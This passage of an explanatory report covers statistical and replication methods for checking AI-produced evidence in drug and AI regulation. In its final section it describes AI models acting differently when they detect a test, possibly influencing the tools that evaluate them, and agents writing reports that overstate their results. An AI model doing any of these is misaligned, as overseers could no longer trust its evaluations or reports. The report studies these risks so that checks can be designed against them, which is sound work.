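Expert labels can also correct the result that the applicant reports. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to do this without any assumptions about how the AI works or how good it is. Their estimate is the AI's average over all the cases, minus the average amount by which the AI exceeded the experts in the cases they checked:

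corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x) − (1/n) Σ (f(x) − y)

Here f(x) is the AI's answer, y is the experts' answer, N is the number of cases that only the AI assessed, and n is the number that the experts also checked.

Suppose an AI classifies 40% of 10,000 patients as responders to a drug. In another 500 patients from the same population, the AI classifies 41% as responders and experts classify 36%. The AI's figure is 5 percentage points too high in the checked cases, so the corrected estimate is 40% − 5% = 35%.

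The estimate has two sources of uncertainty, the limited number of checked cases and the limited number of cases overall:

variance = (variance of f(x) − y) / n + (variance of f(x)) / N

If the AI and the experts disagree on 45 of the 500 patients, the variance of their differences is 45/500 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The variance of the AI's answers is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The 95% margin is then

1.96 × √(0.0875/500 + 0.24/10,000) ≈ 2.8 points

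| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, 10,000 patients | 40% | ±1.0 points |
| Experts alone, 500 patients | 36% | ±4.2 points |
| AI corrected with the experts' labels | 35% | ±2.8 points |

The estimate from the AI alone is the least accurate even though it has the narrowest margin of error, because that margin accounts for chance but not for the AI's tendency to find too many responders. To reach a margin of 2.8 points without the AI, the experts would have to label about 1,160 patients instead of 500.

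Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on six real problems. One was whether certain chemical changes to proteins are more common in the parts of a protein that have no fixed structure. Detecting the link took 316 labeled examples with predictions from AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein structures, and 799 without them. The reduction was proportionally much smaller in a study of health insurance, from 6,653 labels to 5,569. When the researchers instead treated the AI's predictions as true, the confidence interval missed the right answer in all six problems.

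Survey statisticians have long used the estimate for an average, which they call the "difference estimator", and this history should make it easier for a regulator to accept.

A poor AI can make the corrected estimate less precise than the experts' labels alone. If the AI and the experts disagreed on 125 of the 500 patients instead of 45, the margin would be 4.5 points, compared with 4.2 for the experts alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the AI an adjustable weight:

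estimate = experts' average + weight × (AI's average over all cases − AI's average in the checked cases)

A weight of 1 gives the original method's 35%, while a weight of 0 ignores the AI and gives the experts' 36%. The data determine the weight that makes the margin smallest. With 45 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.76, which gives 35.2% with a margin of 2.6 points. With 125 disagreements, the best weight drops to about 0.44 and the margin is 3.7 points, so even this mediocre AI narrows the margin a little.

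Statisticians have to calculate the correction separately for each group in a drug trial. In the earlier example, a useless drug changes how liver cells take up a stain. An AI that scores biopsies, as AIM-NASH does, finds 40% responders on the drug and 32% on placebo, although 20% of each group really improved. Separate corrections would subtract 20 points from the drug group's figure and 12 from the placebo group's, which would remove the false benefit. A single correction would subtract 16 points from each, leaving 24% on the drug and 16% on placebo, the same false difference of 8 points.

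### When the correction fails

The method depends on the checked cases showing how the AI errs in the other cases. They can't show this if the company trained the AI on the same labels, which is another case of data leakage. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, measured the effect with data on house prices. When half of the AI's training examples also served as the labels for the correction, most of the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only about half the time. They were also less than half as wide as the intervals from the labels alone, so the worst results looked the most precise.

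A company with few labels may have only those labels both to train its AI and to measure the AI's errors. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a way to use them for both. The company divides its labels into, say, five parts and trains five versions of the AI, each on four of the parts. It then measures each version's errors only on the part that version wasn't trained on.

The correction also fails if a case's true outcome affects its chance of being in the sample. Suppose 35% of patients respond, but responders are twice as likely to return for the visit at which experts examine them, so about 52% of the examined patients are responders. If the AI makes the same kinds of errors as in the example above, the correction will be about 2.4 points instead of 5, and the corrected estimate will be about 38%. When Song and colleagues deliberately oversampled expensive houses, every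 method they tried gave biased results, including the one that used only the labels.

Labels from one population may not be enough to estimate an AI's errors in another. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) considers an AI that recognizes items of clothing in small images and must also work on images rotated by 20 degrees. Under the paper's assumptions about how much the error rate could change, no number of labels for upright images was enough to estimate the errors on rotated ones with the required precision, but labels for both kinds were. An applicant that plans to use its AI at new hospitals should therefore spend part of its labeling budget there, even if labels from its usual hospitals are cheaper.

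If the two populations differ only in ways that the company has recorded, such as age, statisticians can sometimes reweight the labels, but reweighting can't account for differences that nobody recorded. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that existing versions of the method had no general way to do this reweighting, and proposes one.

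The formula can be unreliable for rare outcomes even when the experts find no errors in the sample. If they agree with the AI on all 500 checked patients, the formula sets the AI's error rate to zero. But by the same arithmetic as for the clean audit sample, up to 0.6% of the AI's answers could be wrong, or 60 patients in 10,000. That hardly matters when 35% of patients respond, but it matters a great deal if the AI is counting a side effect that occurs in 10 of the 10,000.

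A regulator can't detect most of these failures from the submitted numbers. Song and colleagues think researchers mostly can't test whether the checked cases are typical or whether the AI has already seen them, so they ask researchers to document where the model came from. A reviewer should accept a corrected estimate only if it comes with a record of who chose the checked cases and what data went into the AI.

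The correction also applies only to averages. It can show that the count of responders among the 10,000 patients is about 500 too high, but not which patients were misclassified. For a model like Drug A's, which decides whether each participant may go home, a corrected average would not protect the participants it wrongly sends home.

### Forecasts that adjust a randomized trial

Statisticians can also combine AI predictions with real results in trials. They can make a randomized comparison more precise by adjusting it for an AI's forecasts of how each participant would do on placebo, based on the participant's condition at the start.

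In prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA, a company trains a model on patients from the control groups of earlier trials and on other historical records. It then makes one forecast for each new participant, and the statisticians fit the equation

outcome = a + b × treatment + c × forecast + random variation

where treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for the placebo, and b is the estimated effect of the drug. If the forecasts are worthless, c comes out close to zero and the analysis nearly ignores them. If they are 3 points too high for everyone, the error is the same in both groups and cancels out.

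The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) accepted the method for the main analysis of trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory test. It concluded that, in large enough trials, protection against false positives is "not dependent on the choice or performance of the prognostic model".

The benefit depends on the correlation between the forecasts and the actual outcomes. According to Yang (2026) in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 minus the square of this correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 25%, so a trial that would have needed 400 participants needs about 300. The variance falls by only 9% with a correlation of 0.3, and by 49% with a correlation of 0.7. Yang cites a reanalysis of an Alzheimer's trial in which forecasts reduced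 the variance by about 9% to 15%, consistent with correlations between 0.3 and 0.4.

Part of this saving may be available without AI. If disease severity at the start of the trial has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, adjusting for it alone reduces the number of participants needed by 16%. An AI forecast with a correlation of 0.5 then reduces that number by only about another 11%. The EMA therefore expects companies to compare the method with ordinary adjustment before they choose it.

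Suppose a company plans on a correlation of 0.5 between forecasts and outcomes and enrolls 300 participants instead of 400, but the correlation turns out to be 0.3. A trial designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a useful drug would then have about a 72% chance, or 68% if the forecasts are worthless. In all three cases, a useless drug has the same 5% chance of producing a significant result.

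*Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* describes the lower chance of success as a risk for the sponsor. Most of its authors work at Unlearn.AI, the company that developed PROCOVA. Patients also lose if a useful drug fails, so regulators have some reason to care. The paper suggests a good safeguard. Partway through the trial, statisticians who don't know which participants received the drug measure how well the forecasts correlate with outcomes, and the sponsor enrolls more people if the correlation is too low.

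The EMA did not qualify any procedure for building the forecasting model. It warned that complex models may overfit, and told companies to measure the correlation on independent data and allow for a lower correlation in the new trial. It also wants trials to stay large enough for their other purposes. For example, if 150 people receive the drug and none of them has a particular side effect, it could still occur in up to 2% of patients, compared with 1.5% if 200 people receive the drug.

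The protection also depends on forecasting only from information collected before treatment. If a forecast used a blood test from the fourth week, the drug might already have changed the result, and adjusting for the forecast would then remove part of the drug's real effect.

### Virtual patients in place of a control group

A company could use the same forecasts to replace a control group. It would give everyone the drug and compare each participant with a "digital twin", the AI's prediction of how that person would have done without the drug. The estimated effect is the average difference between the actual outcomes and the predictions.

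An error in the predictions no longer cancels out. Suppose patients with a certain disease lose 10 points a year on a scale of physical ability, whether or not they take a useless new drug. The company trained its AI on patients from a time when care was worse, so the AI predicts a loss of 13 points. The drug will therefore appear to save 3 points a year. With 400 participants whose outcomes vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error would be only about 1 point.

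Yang points out that a trial without a control group contains no data for estimating this bias. Good performance on past patients doesn't rule it out, because care, the kinds of people who enroll and the way doctors measure the outcome may all have changed. A model with a given accuracy may be suitable for adjusting a randomized comparison but not for replacing the control group, where model influence is far higher.

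In *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026) argue for virtual controls. All five authors work at Unlearn.AI. They argue that trials without a control group are sometimes the only ethical or practical option, and that companies often analyze such trials with cruder comparisons than digital twins. They state openly that their method assumes there are past patients similar to every kind of participant in the trial, and that the company has measured every difference between the two groups that affects the outcome. They acknowledge that the second assumption, which randomization makes unnecessary, may be the strongest one they make.

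Their preferred analysis uses the AI's errors on real past patients to correct its predictions, giving more weight to patients who resemble the trial's participants. This is close to prediction-powered inference, except that the labels come from a different population. If the past patients differ from the participants in a way nobody measured, the correction will be wrong too.

Bertolini and colleagues tested the approach on two completed randomized trials, one of about 300 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and one of about 600 with Huntington's disease. They treated each group in turn as a trial without controls and compared it with outside data. The correct effect for a placebo group is zero, and for a treated group they used the original trial's result as the standard. The preferred method was off by an average of about 6% of a standard deviation in the ALS trial and 14%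 in the Huntington's trial. Other methods, including matching each participant with a similar past patient, were off by about 11% in the ALS trial and 14% to 23% in the Huntington's trial.

Most of the confidence intervals for these errors included zero, and part of the average error must be chance, since even an unbiased method has some random error. But the intervals don't rule out a bias large enough to matter. If the whole 14% were a bias in the drug's favor, a useless drug tested on 400 people would have roughly an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. Two trials, both in diseases with plenty of past data, are too few to show that such biases are rare.

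The EMA's *Development of a reflection paper on the use of external controls* calls randomized trials the gold standard for causal conclusions, but accepts that in some situations the controls may come from outside the trial. Its *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) recommends drafting guidance on trials with external controls, and lists exchangeable data sources and compatible measurements among the requirements. External controls are most convincing when the drug's effect is very large. If nearly all patients with a disease die within a year and 80% of those on a new drug are still alive after two, no plausible error in the predictions could explain the difference.

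### Predicting what the drug does

Some developers also simulate the treated patients. To be useful as evidence about a drug, such a simulator has to predict the drug's effect and not just the usual course of the disease. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using results from 7,207 registered trials. Each model predicted the difference between the treated and control groups twice, once with full information and once with everything that identified the treatment removed.

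On yes-or-no outcomes, a conventional machine-learning model trained on the registry had 21% less error than a forecaster that always predicts the average effect. The same kind of model did better, with 30% less error, when it had no information about the treatment. It had learned which diseases and trial designs tend to produce large differences, and the details of the drug only added noise.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had 57% less error than the simple forecaster when it was told the treatment and 46% less when it wasn't. Telling it the treatment therefore cut its error by about a fifth. When Koyun swapped the two groups' descriptions, the model reversed the direction of its prediction 86% of the time, so it was using the treatment information. That information may matter more than these figures suggest, because a language model could often infer the type of drug from the rest of the description.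 On the other hand, the model's training data may have included some of the trials' results. A one-fifth reduction is far too small for a simulation to replace a trial, though newer models may do better.

Whenever an applicant submits simulated treatment effects, regulators could ask for a test of whether the simulator performs equally well when the drug's identity is withheld. If it does, it provides no evidence about that drug. The test requires no new patients.

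### How much real data can overrule the AI

Regulators should prefer designs in which real data can override the AI's output. Expert labels can do this in an audit or a corrected average, and a randomized control group can do it in a trial. But there has to be enough real data to reveal an error that matters.

Suppose the company from the useless-drug example can enroll 400 people. It still uses the AI forecasts, with their 3-point error, but also gives some participants a placebo. The estimated effect is now the average difference between outcome and forecast in the treated group, minus the same average in the control group, so the error cancels.

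| Treated | Real controls | 95% margin | Effect of the 3-point forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | ±2.0 points | None |
| 300 | 100 | ±2.3 points | None |
| 390 | 10 | ±6.3 points | None, but the trial can detect only very large benefits |
| 400 | 0 | ±1.0 points | A false benefit of 3 points |

With 100 controls instead of 200, three-quarters of the participants receive the drug and the margin grows by only 0.3 points. This is often a reasonable compromise when patients are reluctant to join a trial in which half of them get a placebo. Ten controls would add little, and the company might be tempted to rely on its virtual patients anyway. If a disease is too rare to find even 100 controls, the company should state how large a forecast error would erase the drug's apparent benefit, so that the regulator can judge whether such an error is plausible.

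## Independent replication and shared errors

An audit or a control group allows real data to override the AI's output, but the applicant usually still runs the trial, stores the files and writes the analysis code. Independent replication means obtaining the result again with people, tools or data that the applicant doesn't control. The second result's value as evidence depends on what it still shares with the first.

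### Four ways to repeat a result

Suppose Drug A's maker reports that its AI caught 45 of the 50 life-threatening reactions in its test set, a sensitivity of 90%. The regulator could rerun the company's code, reanalyze its raw data, build a different model, or ask for new data.

If the regulator reruns the code on the company's files, it should get 45 again. Any other number would mean that the company submitted the wrong version, changed something by hand or left out a step. The FDA asks drug companies for the programs behind their main efficacy results, so its reviewers can follow the calculation and often repeat it. But if the code contains an error, such as a mix-up between two units of measurement, rerunning it will repeat the error.

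A reanalysis starts from individual patients' records. The regulator's statistician might discover that the company had dropped five people with reactions because some of their blood tests were missing, and that the AI would have sent all five home. The sensitivity is then 45 out of 55, or 82%. Rerunning the code would not reveal this if it starts from a file without those five people.

A model built by someone else might recommend keeping 12 participants in the hospital whom the company's AI would recommend sending home. Reviewers could then read those 12 participants' records first, although the disagreement doesn't show which model is right.

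Some errors are in the records. In the earlier trials, the company kept everyone in the hospital for 24 hours. If a few reactions began on the second day, after people had gone home, the records may list those people as healthy. Every model and reanalysis that uses these records will repeat the mistake, and only a new study that follows participants for longer would correct it.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it usually repeats |
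|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Wrong model version, manual changes, missing steps | Mistakes in the code or the data |
| Reanalyzing the raw data | Unjustified exclusions, coding mistakes, a favorable choice of analysis | Mistakes in the original records |
| Building a different model | Peculiarities of the applicant's model | Mistakes in data or assumptions that both models use |
| Collecting new data | Mistakes in the old records, changes in patients or care | Mistakes in a measuring method that both studies use |

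The FDA receives data on individual patients with most applications for new drugs, so its statisticians can run their own analyses. In Europe, by contrast, the EMA (2022) described its committee's clinical assessments as based mainly on summaries and study reports written by the companies. In September 2022 it began a pilot to reanalyze patient-level data in about ten applications, and EMA's *Clinical study data pilot* (2024) counts nine applications by November 2024. The analyses covered how well the drugs worked, how their effects depended on the amount in the body, and which trial sites to inspect.

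The pilot tests having the work done by the national assessment team, EMA employees or a contractor. According to EFSPI's *Submission of individual patient data from clinical trials*, relevant results go into the assessment report, and the regulator may ask the company to replicate them. Companies take part voluntarily, so the pilot can't show how often a reanalysis would catch an applicant with something to hide. EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) describes preparations for possible wider use. The EMA notes that regulators can already request such data, and the European Commission's proposed reform of medicines law would have companies submit them with every initial application.

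Reanalysis can miss the errors of an AI that assessed the evidence. The EMA defines raw data as individual patient data in a structured electronic format. In a liver trial, that would normally be a table of each patient's biopsy scores, and if an AI gave the scores, its errors are already in the table. In the earlier example of the useless liver drug, a statistician who reanalyzes the table will find the same false benefit. For AI-assessed evidence, regulators should therefore treat the slides, scans or notes as the raw data.

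Nuclear regulators have the most experience with checking results by running a different model. The NRC has its own computer codes for simulating accidents, and its staff can use them to check a company's prediction of how a plant would respond. A branch chief should first approve the staff's reasons for this "confirmatory analysis", including why they couldn't rely on the application or why their own calculation would be more efficient. The agency also uses such calculations for its own risk models. NRC's *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis To Support Specific Success Criteria* does this for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Success criteria specify which equipment has to work to keep the core safe. Two codes from different organizations may still rely on the same published experiments, and would then share any errors in them.

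Drug regulators ask for two models in one narrow area, the assessment of impurities that might damage DNA. ICH's M7 guideline calls for one prediction from expert-written rules and another from a statistical model. The methods differ, but both may be based on data from the same bacterial tests.

Regulators seldom collect new data themselves, although government laboratories in Europe test samples from many vaccine batches before sale. More often the regulator asks the applicant for another study, as the FDA does when it expects two trials. The second trial has new patients, but the company may use the same AI to score both. With 250 people per group, the AI's error gave the useless liver drug a 46% chance of showing a significant benefit in one trial, and so a 21% chance of showing one in both if the same AI scores them. Without that error, the chance of showing a benefit in both would be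 about 1 in 1,600.

### When two checkers miss the same faults

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. More generally, if each misses a share p,

both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their errors, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. Once the first checker has missed a fault, the second misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%.

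The same arithmetic applies to evidence of safety. If a product has a 50% probability of being safe, passing the test that 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones pass raises that probability to 90%. Passing a second test of the same quality would raise it to 99% if the tests are independent, but only to 94% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

A less accurate second checker can therefore be the better choice if its errors are independent of the first's. If it misses 30% of faults, the two together miss 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, compared with 5.5% when the second checker is more accurate but its errors are correlated with the first's. A slow laboratory assay or a tired pathologist may therefore be a more useful check on an AI's answer than a second excellent AI.

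Software engineers once hoped to make programs fail independently by having separate teams write them. In "N-version programming", several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

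Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their errors had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Programs from different universities also failed together, perhaps because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

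Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. Forty years after the original study, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, which used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Of a million further tests, 429 caused at least two of these 48 programs to fail, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake, which different models made in all three languages, was to use the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

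Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed, but the others failed about 416 tests each on average, which suggests that most of their members shared an error.

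Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs' errors had been independent. When one model had written all the programs, that share was below 30%. An applicant that uses the same model to write and check its analysis should expect the check to give little protection against errors.

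### How often language models share errors

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Some of this agreement is expected, because some wrong answers are plausible enough to mislead people too. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore poor evidence that they are independent.

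Polling many models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose that answer.

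Statisticians can express this loss as the number of independent checkers that would carry the same information:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the actual number of checkers and r the average correlation of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time.

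The correlation can be much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The formula gives these effective numbers:

| Average correlation of errors | 3 checkers | 9 checkers | 100 checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (low end for human forecasters) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
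| 0.39 (Kohli's nine models) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 (the three forecasting models) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If ten models score each of 200 patients, the trial still has 200 patients, but an applicant could easily claim false precision by treating the scores as 2,000 separate observations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes ten AI judges whose votes carried as much information as those of 3.5 independent judges. An analysis that counted every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79% of the panels tested, compared with 52% for one that counted each judged pair once.

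Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Most of the models in these papers are also no longer current. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are probably no more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and so did Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. If two better models each miss 2% of faults with a correlation of 0.8, both miss 1.6%. That is much better than 5.5%, but the first model alone would miss only 2%, so the second adds little.

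A regulator that wants a second AI should look for one with different weaknesses. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how much space was saved when two models' texts were compressed together, a sign of shared patterns in the writing. After a correction for chance, the pairs with the least in common agreed on errors about half as much as the pairs with the most in common. The overall link between shared patterns and shared errors was weak, so this measure could help a regulator draw up a shortlist but could not prove independence. To prove independence, the regulator has to run both models on cases with known faults and count how many both miss.

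### AI on both sides of a review

The FDA launched Elsa, its language model for staff, in June 2025. The next month, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen it cite studies that don't exist. In December the agency announced AI agents for premarket reviews, inspections and administrative work. The FDA's reported uses of AI grew by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center count that Bilodeau cites.

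The FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer (Sridhar Mantha) have since left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, says AI remains a top priority, and in November 2026 the agency's website still described AI tools for its employees. Someone at the agency needs to know how often those tools are wrong, and the departures make it less clear who that is.

A reviewer can discover an invented study by searching for it. An omission is harder to notice, especially if the regulator's AI makes the same one as the applicant's. Suppose a trial's records contain 1,000 serious side effects, and the applicant's AI misses 100 of them. The regulator's AI, which also misses 10%, reads the same records. If the two systems' errors are independent, the regulator's AI misses 10 of those 100. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it misses 55, and the reviewer sees two systems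 that mostly agree.

Applicants can also make the regulator's AI useless without meaning to. A company that can buy the same model will sensibly use it to look for weaknesses in its application, and revise the text until the model flags no more problems. Some revisions will fix real problems and others will only change the wording. Once every company does this, applications for safe and unsafe products alike will pass the model's review, and a pass will have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The regulator should publish its standards but keep its prompts and test cases confidential.

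Agencies could measure how often their AI tools miss the same faults as applicants' models before relying on those tools. They could plant, say, 200 faults in copies of old applications and have both their own AI and the models that applicants commonly use look for them. If the agency's tool misses only 20% of all the faults but 75% of those that the applicants' models miss, it is a poor check on AI-written applications.

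A fault that both AIs miss becomes dangerous when a clean AI result shortens the human review. If the reviewer reads everything anyway and uses the AI only for extra leads, the missed fault leaves the review no worse than before. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a compromise for panels of AI fact-checkers. It estimates when their agreement is unreliable and sends the risky acceptances to be checked against evidence. In a drug review, that check would mean opening the patient's file.

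### Proofs that a computer can check

For some results, the maker's honesty and skill hardly matter. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Nobody could read that much in a day, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds:

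1. The statement is the right one. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

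Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the results of checks that he ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This means an Anthropic AI helped both to find the proof and to check it. Claude only ran checking programs, including some that outsiders had written. It did not give its opinion of the proof, which would have been a serious weakness. The programs worked on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them. Anyone who distrusts Claude can run the programs again, and one of them checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

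This kind of evidence also stays reliable when someone makes many attempts and reports only the one that passed. A sound proof checker rejects every false proof, so the regulator wouldn't need to know how many attempts failed first.

People still have to judge whether the theorem, as stated, means what they think it means. A proof checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, just as a model can accurately answer a badly worded question of interest.

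Most safety claims can't have such a proof because they depend on facts about the world. For example, someone has to observe a drug's effects on the liver to find out whether it causes injury. A proof could show that Drug A's program never sends home a participant whose kidney test is missing, but not that the participants it does send home are safe.

Even for software, a proof may cover only part of the claim. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then test whether the production code behaves the same way. Those tests can miss differences between the model and the code.

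Applicants could still use proofs for the parts of a safety case that are pure logic or arithmetic. For example, the maker of an insulin pump could prove that its control program never sets a dose above a specified maximum. Reviewers would then have more time for questions that need measurements, such as whether the pump delivers the dose the program sets and whether the maximum is safe.

### Choosing a check

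Rerunning an applicant's code takes little work if the applicant has kept a complete record and a frozen copy of the model. For low-risk models, regulators could rerun the code for one in ten applications, chosen at random. This would catch few errors directly, but applicants would not know in advance which applications would be chosen, so all of them would have to keep their analyses in working order.

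A reanalysis takes a skilled statistician much longer, though it may save time elsewhere. The EMA says the benefits of having patient-level data include fewer questions to companies, shorter pauses while they answer, and better use of inspections. Patient privacy is a reason to limit who sees the records and where, but not a good reason to withhold them from a regulator that already handles confidential files.

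A different model is expensive to build, but a regulator can reuse it for many applications. The regulator could also train it on data from many companies, which no applicant could match. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the regulator would then be using one company's unpublished failures to help judge a competitor's drug, and the law may not allow this without the companies' consent. Training only on public data avoids this problem but makes the model more likely to share errors with the applicant's model.

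Collecting new data is usually the slowest and most expensive option in medicine, but not always. An inspector could measure the contents of 300 vials of Drug B in less time than it would take to build a second camera system. Drug B's model risk is medium, and periodic measurements like this by someone outside the company would suit it better than reanalyzing the AI's readings.

For a high-risk model such as Drug A's, the regulator should reanalyze the original records and require data on outcomes that occurred after the company froze the model. Keeping the first 300 participants in the hospital would provide some of this data in a trial the company already plans to run. A different model is most useful where new data would come too late or would be unethical to collect, as with reactor accidents and birth defects.

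The NRC's staff need a reason to do their own calculation. For high-risk AI evidence, drug regulators could reverse this rule and require reviewers to explain in writing why they accepted an applicant's result without any replication.

The regulator and the applicant should also agree in advance on what counts as a failed replication. If Drug A's AI has a true sensitivity of 90%, it will catch 41 or fewer of the next 50 reactions about 6% of the time. The applicant will then blame bad luck, while a skeptical reviewer will say the result proves the first test was misleading. Fifty reactions are too few to settle that disagreement, so the plan should say how many more cases to collect before deciding.

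## AI companies that test their models with their own models

Unlike a drug, an advanced AI model may act differently during a test, because it can often work out from the details of a task that it is being tested. When the product is an AI model, the company that makes it also supplies the tool that tests it and sometimes the AI that writes the safety report, and all three may be the same model. If a language model grades a copy of itself, the grader probably shares the product's blind spots. AIM-NASH, the biopsy scorer, doesn't have this problem because it has nothing in common with the drugs whose effects it measures.

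Unlike drug companies, AI companies also mostly don't need outside permission to release a product. Instead, they publish their safety evidence in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results, and in risk reports, which argue that the danger from the company's models is acceptably low.

### Where AI does the testing

Anthropic uses its Claude models at nearly every stage of testing. In the automated audits described in its system cards, one Claude model invents a situation and plays the people in it, the model under test responds, and a Claude model grades the transcript. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that staff used that model to debug the software for its own evaluations and to analyze the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could influence the tools meant to measure it. The April system card for Claude Opus 4.7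 includes a review by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, of the card's alignment assessment, which covers whether Opus 4.7 reliably acts as intended.

Each of these jobs can go wrong in a way that makes the product look safer than it is:

| What the AI does | Possible error in the product's favor | A check that doesn't depend on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writes test cases | Leaves out dangers it doesn't recognize | Outsiders add their own cases |
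| Runs the tests | Drops runs that crashed or ended early | A log lists every run that started |
| Grades the results | Accepts the tested model's bad excuses | People grade a random sample without seeing the AI's grades |
| Reviews the report | Overlooks what the authors left out | An outside reviewer starts from the raw results |

Companies also use AI to search for incidents. In 2026 Anthropic found four cases in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

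At five minutes per transcript, people would need about 380 working years to read that many, so only an AI could do this search. But finding four out of four known incidents is weak evidence that the search works, because the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to about 40%. All four also occurred in cybersecurity tests built by one partner, and the search may do worse on other kinds of incidents. Anthropic could measure this by hiding 100 realistic staged incidents of various kinds among the transcripts. If Claude found them all, the lower end of the interval would be about 96%.

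### Write-ups that flatter the AI

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the agents had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' write-ups overstated their results, which is a reason to be wary of an AI's account of its own tests.

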